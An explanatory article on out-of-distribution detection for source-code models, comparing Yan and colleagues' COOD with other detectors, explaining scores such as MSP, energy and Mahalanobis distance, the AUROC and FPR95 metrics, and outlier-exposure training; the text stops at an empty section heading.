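# Out-of-distribution detection for models of source code: training on familiar code alone or with a few outlier samples

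## Code models, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source or process than a model's training data. All other inputs are in-distribution (ID). Researchers have studied OOD detection for years in photographs and ordinary text, but only recently in source code. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui, 2021) describes it as a neglected problem for models that read programs. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yan, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studies it for functions paired with the comments that describe them. A detector can train on familiar code alone or also on a small number of outliers, which are samples known to be OOD.

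### What a code model computes

A code model is a neural network trained to process source code. A classifier sorts programs into a fixed set of categories. POJ104, a common test for classifiers, holds 52,000 C programs in 104 classes. A vulnerability detector is usually a classifier with two categories, vulnerable and safe. A code search model takes a request in plain English and looks for code that fulfils it. *On the Effectiveness of Transfer Learning for Code Search* (Salza, Schwizer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example query "how to convert string to int in java", which should bring up a line that calls `Integer.parseInt`.

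Counting shared words does not work well for code search. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who types "read JSON data" and needs a method named `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`. Search models therefore compare numerical representations of meaning. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents such as SWE-agent and Cursor also rely on code search to find the right files before they edit anything.

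The encoder produces these stand-ins. It takes a comment or a function and returns a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that places the text in a space where related items should lie close together. Yan and colleagues use GraphCodeBERT (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) for their main experiments. It first splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector that encodes the token and its position. For code, it adds the data flow, a graph that records where each variable's value comes from. In `v = max_value - min_value`, two arrows lead to `v`, one from each variable on the right. The graph helps when a variable has an uninformative name like `v`.

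The starting vectors then pass through a stack of Transformer layers, which language models also use. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors. Because of a mask, variables in the data-flow graph exchange information mainly along the graph's arrows and with the code tokens they stand for. The last layer produces one vector per token, and Yan and colleagues average these into a single vector for the whole comment or function.

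The network has to be trained before any of this works. Guo and colleagues trained it on 2.3 million functions in six programming languages, together with their documentation. One exercise picks 15% of the tokens, hides most of them and trains the network to restore the originals. A second removes arrows from the data flow, and a third removes links between variables and code tokens. In both, the network learns to predict what was removed. A second round of training, on a particular task such as search, then adjusts the encoder so that a comment and its own function get similar vectors.

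Similar here usually means a high cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1. To answer a query, the search engine encodes it, compares it with the stored vector of every function and returns the functions in order of similarity. The eleven embedding models that Xue and colleagues tested in 2026, the largest with 8 billion parameters, still rank code in this way.

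### From GitHub comments to Stack Overflow questions

Training a code search model takes a very large number of queries with known correct answers, and nobody has such a collection. Husain and colleagues, at GitHub and Microsoft Research, built a substitute by gathering functions from public GitHub repositories and treating each function's documentation as a search query. Each function and its natural-language description form a comment–code pair. The team shortened the documentation to its first paragraph and removed comments of fewer than three tokens, functions of fewer than three lines, and near-duplicates. About 2 million pairs remained. The resulting corpus, CodeSearchNet, became standard training material for code models, including GraphCodeBERT.

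Its makers warned that documentation is a poor substitute for a query. The person who writes a comment has usually just written the code and reuses its vocabulary. Someone who posts a question on Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, has no code yet and may not know what the relevant functions are called.

In *Enriching Query Semantics for Code Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nong and colleagues (2021) found a way to measure how much that matters. Programmers who borrow a solution from Stack Overflow sometimes link to the post in a comment. Wang and colleagues collected GitHub code with such links, so they had two texts for the same piece of code, the programmer's description and the original question. In one of their examples, the description contains `cv2` and `filter2D`, which also occur in the code, while the question is "How to remove noise from a picture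 in Python?"

Three search models trained on CodeSearchNet each had to pick the right code from among 999 wrong candidates. The score was the mean reciprocal rank (mRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a first place earns 1 and a fourth place 0.25. When questions replaced descriptions, mRR fell by an average of 12.8% for Java and 32.9% for Python. The strongest model lost the most, falling from 0.322 to 0.196 on Python.

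Since the code stayed the same, the loss must come from the text, but unfamiliar wording may not explain all of it. The Python questions average about 12 words and the descriptions about 74, so a question offers fewer clues, and a human expert would probably do worse with it too. The three models are also old. Still, Xue and colleagues report that all eleven of their much newer models score close to zero on a standard ranking measure when given short keyword queries. *VulDec* (2026) reports that vulnerability detectors also lose much of their score on unfamiliar test code.

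The general name for this is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later given. Yan and colleagues write the distribution of training pairs as P(T, C), where T is a comment and C is code. A shift can change the comments, the code, or the relationship between them, and it can also change the distribution of correct answers. Shifts are awkward in practice because they cause no visible failure. For example, a search engine returns its ten nearest functions even if they are all far from the query.

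### The detection task

A detector is an extra component that gives each input a number, the ID score, which is higher for more familiar inputs. The operator sets a threshold, and any input that scores below it counts as OOD. The system can then abstain or forward the input to another model or a person. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a language model that was built to summarise news articles but receives a cooking recipe. With a detector, the system could notify the user that it cannot produce an output, when it might otherwise make something up.

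Setting the threshold requires no outliers. One scores familiar inputs that the model did not train on and picks the value that 95% of the scores exceed. The detector will therefore reject about 5% of familiar inputs. A stricter threshold rejects more outliers but also more familiar inputs.

People easily confuse detection with several related problems. The closest is generalisation, which means performing well on input that differs from the training data. Researchers pursue it with special fine-tuning methods and with continual learning, in which the model keeps training as new data arrive. A detector doesn't improve the code model's performance on unfamiliar input. The two goals can even conflict. If a search model handles Stack Overflow questions well despite not being trained on them, a detector that rejects them all is accurate but blocks queries the model could have handled.

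Defect detection looks for faulty code, which need not be unfamiliar. A function with one wrong variable name may be nearly identical to its correct version, and a flawless function from an unfamiliar source is still an outlier. Yan and colleagues do include buggy code as one of the four kinds of shift they test, reasoning that a model trained on good code may misread it. A third problem is monitoring running systems for failures and security incidents. Operations teams do this with logs, response times and traces rather than source code, but their literature calls it "anomaly detection", a term some machine-learning researchers also use for OOD detection.

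Bui adds a test that renames a variable, or turns a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A model whose predictions stay stable may still have no way to recognise a program unlike any in its training set.

### What the detector trains on

There are three types of detector, distinguished by the OOD samples used in training. A supervised detector is an ordinary two-way classifier trained on plenty of ID and OOD samples. However, OOD code has no natural boundary, and nobody can collect a representative sample of it. An unsupervised detector, such as Yan and colleagues' COOD, trains on ID data only. A weakly supervised detector, such as their COOD+, trains on ID data plus a small share of samples known to be OOD. For COOD+, outliers of each kind make up 1% of the training data.

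In OOD detection, "unsupervised" means only that the detector is trained without OOD samples. It may still use any number of labels for the code model's own task. Several of the unsupervised methods that Yan and colleagues compare with COOD use such labels. They treat code search as a yes-or-no question (does this comment belong to this function?), train a classifier on labelled answers, and derive an ID score from the classifier's outputs.

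Weak supervision also has no clear boundary. Training a model to treat an auxiliary set of outliers differently from ID data is called outlier exposure, and the auxiliary set can be any size. For code classification, Bui used 52,000 familiar programs and sampled 60,000 C programs from another collection as outliers. A good result with that many outliers is not evidence that a few hundred would be enough. The source of the outliers also matters. Some researchers collect real ones, while others make them by corrupting familiar samples, which takes little effort.

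### From network outputs to scores

Most standard scores start from a classifier. For an input x and K classes, the network's last layer produces K raw outputs f₁(x), …, f_K(x), one per class, which the field calls logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each output and divides by the sum. The oldest common ID score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

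MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The intuition is that a classifier should hesitate over strange input and spread its probability over several classes.

A classifier often assigns a high probability to one class even when a program is unlike anything in its training data. The probabilities must add up to 100% over the known classes, and there is no option for "none of these". A classifier trained on the 104 classes of POJ104 will put a web server, or anything else written in C, into one of the 104. Training also shapes the outputs only around the training data, and elsewhere they tend to be extreme. Suppose a familiar program gives one class a score 2 points higher than the only other class, which makes a probability of 88%. If the features of an unfamiliar program point in the same direction but are five times as large, the final layer produces a difference of about 10 points,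 and the probability rises to 99.995%, although nothing about the program justifies the extra certainty.

Yan and colleagues note that a code outlier may get a high in-distribution (ID) score solely because it uses common syntactic patterns. The result is a wrong prediction made with high confidence, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) call a silent failure in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

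The energy score uses the same raw outputs and skips the division:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T).

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Energy is low when at least one class responds strongly, so low energy indicates familiar input, and −E(x) can serve as the ID score. Energy reflects the overall size of the outputs, which the division in MSP discards. For example, outputs of 9, 4 and 3 have the same gaps as outputs of 6, 1 and 0, so MSP is 99.1% for both inputs. With T = 1, the energies are −9.01 and −6.01, and the second input looks less familiar because every class responded more weakly to it. Energy does not fix the runaway outputs described above, because an unfamiliar input that drives one output very high also gets a very low energy.

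The Mahalanobis distance looks one step earlier, at the vector h(x) that enters the last layer. For each class k one computes the average vector μₖ of its training samples, and for all classes together a covariance matrix S, which records how widely samples scatter around their class averages in each direction. The distance, in squared form, is

M(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ),

and −M(x) is the ID score. In words: how far is this input from the nearest class, measured in units of the usual scatter? A gap of 2 counts for a lot along a direction in which familiar samples hardly vary, and for little along one in which they vary by 4.

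No single detection score is best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores on image classifiers and found that the best ones change with the type of network and the severity of the shift. They also describe how the Mahalanobis distance did well on small image benchmarks but looked unstable on a large one until later work normalised the features first. Although their evidence comes from images, it is a reason to be careful with any claim that one score is best for code, especially if the claim is based on a single encoder.

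A code search model has no classes, so it has no maximum softmax probability to use as a score. COOD instead uses the cosine similarity between a comment and the function paired with it as the ID score.

### AUROC and FPR95

Results are mostly reported with two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold and is the probability that a random ID sample scores higher than a random OOD sample. Perfect separation gives 100% and random guessing gives 50%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD samples wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID samples, so lower is better.

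Suppose four familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four outliers score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 16 pairs of one familiar input and one outlier, the familiar input scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 15/16, or 93.75%. With only four familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all four, which requires a threshold of 0.4. One of the four outliers, the one at 0.6, is then accepted too, so FPR95 is 25%. A detector can therefore have an AUROC above 90% and an error rate that few operators would tolerate. This happens here because the one low-scoring familiar input reduces AUROC only slightly but lowers the threshold enough to let an outlier through.

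Neither number depends on how common outliers are, though this matters a great deal in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector with an excellent FPR95 of 4% rejects 96 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495, so only about one rejection in six is correct. Outliers are rarely this scarce in test sets. In the detection tests of Yan and colleagues, familiar pairs make up a fifth of the samples and the four kinds of outlier make up the rest.

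Papers also differ on which class they call "positive", and this changes what FPR95 measures. Yan and colleagues treat ID samples as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Bui treats OOD samples as positive, so FPR95 becomes the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. On the eight scores above, both versions give 25%. If one outlier moves from 0.3 to 0.5, accepting every familiar input lets in two of the four outliers (50%), while catching every outlier wrongly flags one of the four familiar inputs (25%). AUROC is 87.5% either way, as long as the score changes sign along with the classes. FPR95 figures from the two papers therefore measure different errors and cannot be used to rank the detectors. Bui's version also needs known outliers to set the threshold, and somebody running an unsupervised detector would not have them.

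For MSP on four classifiers of C programs, Bui reports AUROC values between 9.74% and 25.46%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If these values are correct, the classifiers tended to be more confident about unfamiliar programs than familiar ones, which extremely large outputs could explain. A score entered with the wrong sign could also produce such low values, in which case MSP actually worked tolerably well.

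## The case for training only on familiar code

The makers of a code model already have everything they need to train a detector on familiar code alone. They have the training data and the encoder, and they can set the threshold using some held-out familiar inputs. They do not have to collect outliers or decide which kinds matter.

### Why leave outliers out

The main argument for training without outliers is that nobody can list every kind in advance. A search model trained on GitHub functions may later receive Stack Overflow questions or code for a library released last month. A detector trained on one kind of outlier may learn whatever separates that kind from familiar code, which may not help it detect other kinds. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, therefore train their detectors for text classifiers on in-distribution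 data only.

Suitable outliers can also be hard to get. *AP-OOD* gives the example of industrial machines that engineers monitor by their sound. A factory can easily record machines that work properly, but defects are too rare to provide a varied collection of recordings of faulty ones.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach to detecting harmful prompts sent to language models. Filters for such prompts usually train on known attacks, so an attacker only has to find a new one. Ganguly and colleagues instead collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and turned them into vectors with three text encoders. Their detector compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbours among the harmless ones and flags it if the result would be unusual for a harmless prompt. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive messages in a collection called OffensEval,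 it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the harmless and offensive texts came from different datasets, so a detector that only recognised the change of dataset would also have scored well.

Training only on familiar code is also practical for code search, because the detector can use the same encoder and training objective as the search model. A search engine already computes the similarity between a query and a function. If that similarity also serves as the ID score, detection requires almost no extra computation, and there is no second network to maintain.

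Sharing the encoder may make unfamiliar code harder to detect. Ganguly and colleagues describe a "fine-tuning paradox" in which a general-purpose encoder groups texts by domain, but fine-tuning it for a particular task breaks up these groups and can leave outliers hidden in the gaps. An encoder fine-tuned for search keeps whatever helps to match comments with functions, but may lose other signs that a piece of code is unfamiliar.

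### How COOD works

Yan and colleagues presented COOD, an unsupervised detector for code, at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2025. It follows the plan above very closely. There are other unsupervised detectors for code, such as LEO, which is for vulnerability data.

COOD starts with two GraphCodeBERT encoders, one for comments and one for functions, that share all their weights, so in effect one network processes both. Sharing weights makes the model smaller, and Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that got state-of-the-art code search results this way. COOD then averages the token vectors to get one vector for the comment and one for the function.

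Contrastive learning then trains the encoder to move the vectors of matching items together and those of non-matching items apart. The training data contains only matching pairs, so Yan and colleagues create non-matching ones within each batch of 64 pairs by combining each comment with the 63 functions that belong to other comments.

The quantity that training reduces is a loss called InfoNCE. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity of comment i and function j, and let τ be a temperature, which Yan and colleagues set to 0.07. The loss for comment i is

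ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ].

The fraction is a softmax like the one in MSP, except that the functions in the batch replace the classes. It gives the probability of picking the right function for comment i, and the loss is close to zero when this probability is close to 1.

In a batch of three, a comment might have a similarity of 0.5 with its own function and of 0.4 and 0.1 with the other two. Dividing by the temperature, τ = 0.07, gives 7.14, 5.71 and 1.43, whose exponentials are about 1,265, 303 and 4. The right function therefore gets a probability of 1,265/1,572, or 80%, and the loss is about 0.22. If more training changes the similarities to 0.8 for the right function and 0.2 and 0.1 for the wrong ones, the probability rises to 99.98% and the loss falls to about 0.0002, so this comment has almost no further influence on training. The loss gets this small because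 the temperature is low. With τ = 1, it would still be 0.72 in the second case.

COOD also runs the calculation in the other direction and picks the right comment for each function. The full loss averages both directions over the N pairs in the batch:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j, i)/τ) ) ].

The second direction is useful for detection as well as search. The first direction depends only on the differences between a comment's similarities, so they could all rise by 0.3 without changing its loss. Scores for different comments would then be on different scales, and no single threshold would work for all of them. The second direction penalizes such a shift, because a comment with inflated similarities becomes a stronger wrong answer for every other function in the batch.

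Training ran for ten passes through the data, with a tenth of the pairs held back for validation. The trained model's ID score for a comment–code pair is the cosine similarity of the pair's two vectors. Yan and colleagues expect a model fine-tuned on familiar pairs to give unfamiliar ones a lower similarity. But the score measures how well a comment and a function match, so a very unusual function could still get a high score if its comment describes it accurately.

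### Four kinds of shifted pair

No benchmark existed for this task, so Yan and colleagues built one. The familiar pairs come from the Python and Java parts of CodeSearchNet. The four kinds of outliers differ in how much of the pair changes.

Out-domain pairs come from Stack Overflow. Yan and colleagues took them from the collection that Salza and colleagues assembled for their work on transfer learning. In each pair, a user's question stands in for the comment and the accepted answer supplies the code. Yan and colleagues compared Python only with Python and Java only with Java, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising the programming language. They also sampled questions and answers whose lengths match those of the familiar comments and functions, because Stack Overflow questions are shorter and a detector could have relied on that difference.

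In a misaligned pair, the comment and the function are each familiar, but the comment does not describe the function. Yan and colleagues created these pairs by shuffling comments among functions. Such mismatches also occur in real repositories, and simple filtering rules do not catch all of them.

In shuffled-comment pairs, the function is unchanged but some of the comment's words are out of order. An algorithm shuffles 20% of selected tokens and leaves punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") in place. For example, "Return the name of the user with the longest password" might become "Return the password of the user with the longest name". The idea came from research that found ordinary language models surprisingly insensitive to scrambled sentences that people struggle to understand.

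In buggy-code pairs, the comment stays the same but the function contains an injected bug. All the bugs are variable misuses, where the code uses the wrong one of the variables available at that point. For example, `v = max_value - min_value` might become `v = max_value - max_value`. Such code often still compiles, and the mistake is hard to detect even with specialised bug detectors.

Yan and colleagues considered collections of real bugs but decided against them. Some have no comments, others do not cover Python or Java, and all would have introduced code from a new source, mixing two distribution shifts. They instead used an existing mutation algorithm designed to produce more natural bugs than older tools do. That choice may matter, since *DeepMutants* (2021) attributes the poor performance of learned bug detectors on real code mainly to a lack of realistic bugs in their training data.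 How closely any of the four kinds resembles the inputs a deployed model receives is a separate question.

Each kind of outlier makes up 20% of the test set, as do the familiar pairs. Yan and colleagues drew the test samples with five random seeds and report the averages. The trained network was the same each time, so these runs do not measure how much retraining COOD would change the results.

### The competing detectors

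COOD is compared with six other unsupervised detectors, each of which pairs one of two ways of training a classifier with one of three ways of scoring its output. All of them use GraphCodeBERT and the yes-or-no version of code search.

The first training method, supervised contrastive learning (SCL), raises the similarity of inputs that have the same label and lowers it for inputs with different labels. Margin-based contrastive learning (MCL), the method of Zhou and colleagues, shrinks the distance between inputs with the same label and pushes inputs with different labels at least a set margin apart. The scores are MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance.

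Zhou and colleagues report that MCL with the Mahalanobis distance detected text outliers almost perfectly when they came from other datasets, but AUROC stayed below 80% when the outliers were held-out classes from the same dataset. We can expect less from a detector trained only on familiar data when outliers are closer to that data.

### Results on Python and Java

Yan and colleagues report the following results for COOD, in percent:

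| Kind of outlier | Python AUROC | Python FPR95 | Java AUROC | Java FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-domain | 86.60 | 48.25 | 92.27 | 40.14 |
| Misaligned | 99.85 | 0.16 | 99.41 | 0.39 |
| Shuffled-comment | 72.82 | 85.18 | 75.78 | 86.88 |
| Buggy-code | 49.17 | 93.58 | 48.72 | 95.04 |
| Overall | 80.50 | 52.31 | 79.05 | 55.95 |

COOD separates misaligned pairs from familiar ones almost perfectly, but on buggy code it does no better than random guessing. Its performance on Stack Overflow pairs and shuffled comments falls in between. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar Python pairs, COOD also accepts almost half of the Stack Overflow pairs and 85% of the shuffled comments. These error rates are its FPR95, which would be 95% for random guessing.

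InfoNCE may contribute to this gap between a decent AUROC and a poor FPR95. If a comment has a similarity of 0.5 with its own function and of 0.1 and 0 with the two wrong ones, its loss is already only about 0.004, so training does little to raise the 0.5. Some familiar pairs can therefore keep a fairly low similarity without harming the search model, and these pairs lower the threshold.

The six competitors reach these AUROC values, with Python before the slash and Java after it:

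| Detector | Out-domain | Misaligned | Shuffled-comment | Buggy-code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL + MSP | 78.21 / 85.15 | 49.80 / 58.93 | 60.91 / 58.51 | 49.23 / 49.01 | 60.79 / 62.91 |
| SCL + energy | 77.76 / 84.00 | 65.07 / 55.27 | 61.24 / 60.07 | 49.58 / 49.13 | 65.09 / 62.12 |
| SCL + Mahalanobis | 73.34 / 82.16 | 73.21 / 79.20 | 68.03 / 64.61 | 53.89 / 46.55 | 68.72 / 68.13 |
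| MCL + MSP | 81.18 / 85.16 | 53.51 / 59.12 | 62.17 / 59.50 | 48.69 / 49.44 | 63.11 / 63.31 |
| MCL + energy | 82.55 / 83.44 | 62.57 / 44.85 | 63.03 / 59.26 | 48.26 / 49.61 | 66.02 / 59.45 |
| MCL + Mahalanobis | 53.05 / 50.36 | 62.47 / 67.11 | 49.23 / 48.44 | 51.13 / 46.68 | 54.31 / 53.00 |

COOD has the best overall result in both languages, by 11 to 12 points. No competitor gets its overall FPR95 below 85%. MCL with the Mahalanobis distance, the combination that Zhou and colleagues found so effective on text, comes last here and is close to chance on Stack Overflow pairs. The fine-tuning paradox could be part of the reason. MCL packs all pairs with the same label close together, and with only two labels, "belongs" and "does not belong", the vectors may retain little else about the code.

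The overall Python figures need a small correction before they can be compared with the Java ones. AUROC against a mixture of outliers is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. For Java, the plain average of COOD's four values is 79.05, exactly the published overall value. For Python it is 77.11, more than three points below the published 80.50, most likely because buggy functions make up less than a quarter of the Python outliers. A share of about 16% would produce the published value, and it roughly fits the six competitors too. Perhaps some functions had no variable that the mutation algorithm could swap. COOD does slightly better on Java than on Python if all four kinds count equally.

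### Misaligned pairs are not new to COOD

Much of COOD's lead comes from misaligned pairs, in which a familiar comment appears next to a familiar function that belongs to another comment. COOD has an advantage on these pairs because InfoNCE trains on such combinations, even though the method is called "unsupervised". Every batch of 64 pairs contains 64 × 63 = 4,032 of them, and the loss falls as their similarity drops relative to that of the true pairs. COOD has therefore already trained on this type of outlier before the test, and only the individual comments and functions are new.

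This is a legitimate approach, and one of its attractions is that the wrong combinations come from familiar data and require no extra data collection. But the main argument for training without outliers is about detecting differences that nobody foresaw. A near-perfect score on misaligned pairs, the one difference built into the training objective, does not support that argument. If all four kinds of difference count equally, COOD leads the best competitor by 10.0 points on Python and 10.9 on Java. Without the misaligned pairs, the lead is 4.4 and 7.6 points.

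The competitors' poor results on misaligned pairs are also less informative than they look. Their classifiers have a class for mismatched pairs, and MSP is the probability of whichever class ranks highest. If a classifier assigns a 98% probability to the mismatched class, the MSP is 98% and the pair counts as very familiar. A classifier could therefore sort every pair correctly and still get an AUROC of around 50%. Yan and colleagues instead write that these detectors rely on the confidence of the "aligned" class, and that the SCL and MCL losses are worse than InfoNCE at learning which comments and functions match. If the score was the probability of the "aligned" class, an AUROC of 49.80 on Python would mean that the classifier had failed to learn the one distinction it was trained to make. That is possible, but a score unsuited to these pairs seems the simpler explanation.

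Out-domain pairs are better evidence, because COOD was trained without Stack Overflow data and still ranks a familiar pair above a Stack Overflow pair in 87% of comparisons for Python and 92% for Java. It beats the best competitor by only 4 points for Python and 7 for Java. It probably succeeds because a Stack Overflow question shares less vocabulary with its answer than a GitHub comment does with its function. This lowers the similarity on average, but many questions match their answers closely enough to pass as familiar.

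### Why a wrong variable goes unnoticed

COOD fails on buggy code for at least two reasons. One is that it averages the token vectors. If a function has 200 tokens and a bug changes the vector of only one, the average moves by 1/200 of that change. In practice the Transformer layers spread the effect to other tokens, but the average is still likely to move only slightly.

Such a small shift is hard to detect because the scores of ordinary functions vary much more. Suppose that the scores of familiar pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that every bug lowers the score of its function by exactly 0.01. AUROC would be only about 53%, even though every buggy function scores below its own correct version, because AUROC compares the buggy function with a random familiar pair. A detector normally has no correct version to compare with either.

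The other cause is the training objective. To find the right function among 64, the encoder needs to capture what a function is about, but it never has to distinguish a function from a near-copy with one variable changed. GraphCodeBERT's input includes the data flow, which would help with this distinction. In the example above, the bug removes the arrow from `min_value` to `v`. But InfoNCE does not reward the encoder for letting this change affect the similarity with the comment.

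Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, provide some evidence that the information exists in the token vectors and gets lost later. They trained linear classifiers on the vectors of several code models, including GraphCodeBERT. In one experiment, they replaced a variable's name in Java functions with that of another variable from the same function, then used only that variable's vectors to predict whether it was the right one. All the models beat a baseline that counts words, and GraphCodeBERT was among the best. In another experiment, they averaged the vectors over each whole program to separate 550 accepted from 384 rejected Python solutions to a single competition problem, and the code models hardly beat the word-counting baseline.

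The two experiments also differ in ways other than the averaging. A rejected solution can have any kind of mistake, and the second dataset is small. The classifiers also trained on labelled examples of correct and incorrect code, whereas an unsupervised detector would have to find any signal in the token vectors without training on buggy code.

### Replacing the average

A defender of unsupervised detection can reasonably argue that averaging is a design choice in COOD and that training without outliers doesn't require it. *AP-OOD* gives a toy example in which averaging fails. Every familiar sequence has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Every outlier also has two tokens, one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The four locations are easy to tell apart, but both kinds of sequence average to roughly (0, 0), so no score that uses only the average can separate them.

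The proposed remedy is attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. The detector learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point that way. In the toy example, if w = (1, 1), the two familiar tokens have dot products with w of 2 and −2. Nearly all the weight goes to the first, so the pooled value is close to 2. Both outlier tokens have a dot product of 0, so their pooled value is 0 whatever the weights are. The detector compares the pooled value of each new sequence with the value for the training data, squares the difference, and sums the squares over several learned directions. If all tokens get equal weight and there are as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance on the plain average.

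Attention pooling works without any outliers in training. For a language model that summarises BBC news articles, the Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors has a mean FPR95 of 39.69% on inputs from four other sources. Attention pooling lowers this to 4.67%. In a translation task, it improves on the best earlier method by much less, from 77.08% to 70.37%.

A detector for code could pool tokens in a similar way, but these results do not show that it would catch misused variables. An article from another publisher probably differs from BBC news in many of its tokens, whereas a misused variable is a single token that would be normal a few lines earlier.

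### Is buggy code out of distribution at all?

The defender's more basic reply is that one bug need not make code unfamiliar. The public repositories behind CodeSearchNet surely contain bugs, so some of the "familiar" functions are faulty too. An injected bug leaves the function's source, style and subject unchanged, and the comment still describes what the function should do.

*AP-OOD* adopts a formal definition that supports this reply. An input x is OOD if p(x) < ε, where p is the probability density of the training data and ε is a small threshold. A wrong variable makes a function less probable, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, but the probabilities of ordinary functions differ by far larger factors, if only because some functions are much longer than others. A buggy function can therefore be more probable than many correct ones, and a detector that ranked inputs perfectly by density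 would then miss it.

Yan and colleagues use a broader definition of OOD, which includes code that a model may process incorrectly even if it looks ordinary. The result near 50% is a failure by that definition but not by the narrower one. Either way, an operator worried about faulty code needs a separate bug detector as well as COOD.

COOD's failure on comments with shuffled words is harder to defend, because these comments are plainly unfamiliar and it still accepts more than 85% of them at the usual threshold. The training objective may again explain why. When the 63 wrong functions in a batch do unrelated things, the words of a comment are usually enough to identify the right one, whatever their order. Order would matter if the same batch contained functions for "convert string to int" and "convert int to string". One could fill batches with such similar functions and still use only familiar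 data. Training on deliberately scrambled comments as wrong answers would probably be more effective, but the detector would then be training on outliers.

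## The case for adding outlier samples to training

COOD accepts scrambled comments and misused variables because its training does not reward the encoder for detecting them. This failure is the first reason to add outliers, since some differences are too small for a detector to pick up unless it has trained on examples of them. These examples are also easy to produce, because a short program can scramble a comment or swap a variable. Yan and colleagues argue that a detector needs so few of these samples that human experts could check them where necessary.

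Training on outlier samples can work without a list of every kind of outlier. An operator who already knows that users will type Stack Overflow questions into a search engine trained on GitHub comments has little reason to keep such questions out of the detector's training data. However, the detector may be much better at detecting the kinds of outliers it trained on than any others.

### Outlier exposure and the energy gap

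Outlier exposure is older than its use on code. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich keep the network's original loss L and add a term for outliers:

L(f(x), y) + λ · L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y).

Here x is a familiar sample with label y, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets the weight of the added term. For a classifier, the added term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier. With the 104 classes of POJ104, an outlier would then have an MSP of about 1%, far below that of a program the classifier recognises. Hendrycks and colleagues use different outliers for training and testing because an operator can rarely know beforehand which outliers will appear in use.

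Two samples can have the same class probabilities but different energy scores. With three classes, outputs of 9, 9 and 9 and outputs of 0, 0 and 0 both give each class a probability of one third, but with T = 1 their energies are −10.1 and −1.1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore train on the energy itself. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the main difference from the earlier method is that the new loss directly widens the energy gap between familiar samples and outliers.

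The loss adds two squared hinge terms to the classifier's usual loss:

L_energy = mean over ID samples of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))².

A hinge term is zero while a sample stays on the right side of a limit, called the margin, and grows once the sample crosses it. The first term penalises familiar samples with an energy above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with an energy below m_out. If m_in is lower than m_out, training opens a gap between the energies of the two groups. Liu and colleagues also tried a single hinge on the difference between the two energies, but the energies then did not stabilise.

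In one example, a classifier that has not yet trained on outliers scores two photographs. The familiar photograph has an energy of −11.19 and the outlier has an energy of −7.11, although their maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) are almost identical (1.0 and 0.99). The best margins for this dataset were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. The familiar photograph is 11.81 above its margin, which gives a penalty of 11.81² ≈ 139, and the outlier is 2.11 below its margin, which gives a penalty of about 4.5. Training lowers the familiar photograph's energy and raises the outlier's.

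On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the energy score without outlier training has an average FPR95 of 33.01% over six collections of outliers. Outlier exposure lowers this to 8.53% and the energy loss to 3.32%. The gains are smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes: FPR95 is 73.60% without outliers, 58.10% with outlier exposure and 47.55% with the energy loss. Training on outliers does not always beat a good score on familiar data, since the Mahalanobis distance reaches 54.04% on CIFAR-100 without outlier exposure, lower than the energy score reaches with it. Each step of training with outliers used 256 of them, drawn from a collection of 80 million web images, and only 128 familiar photographs.

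### Energy-bounded learning for code

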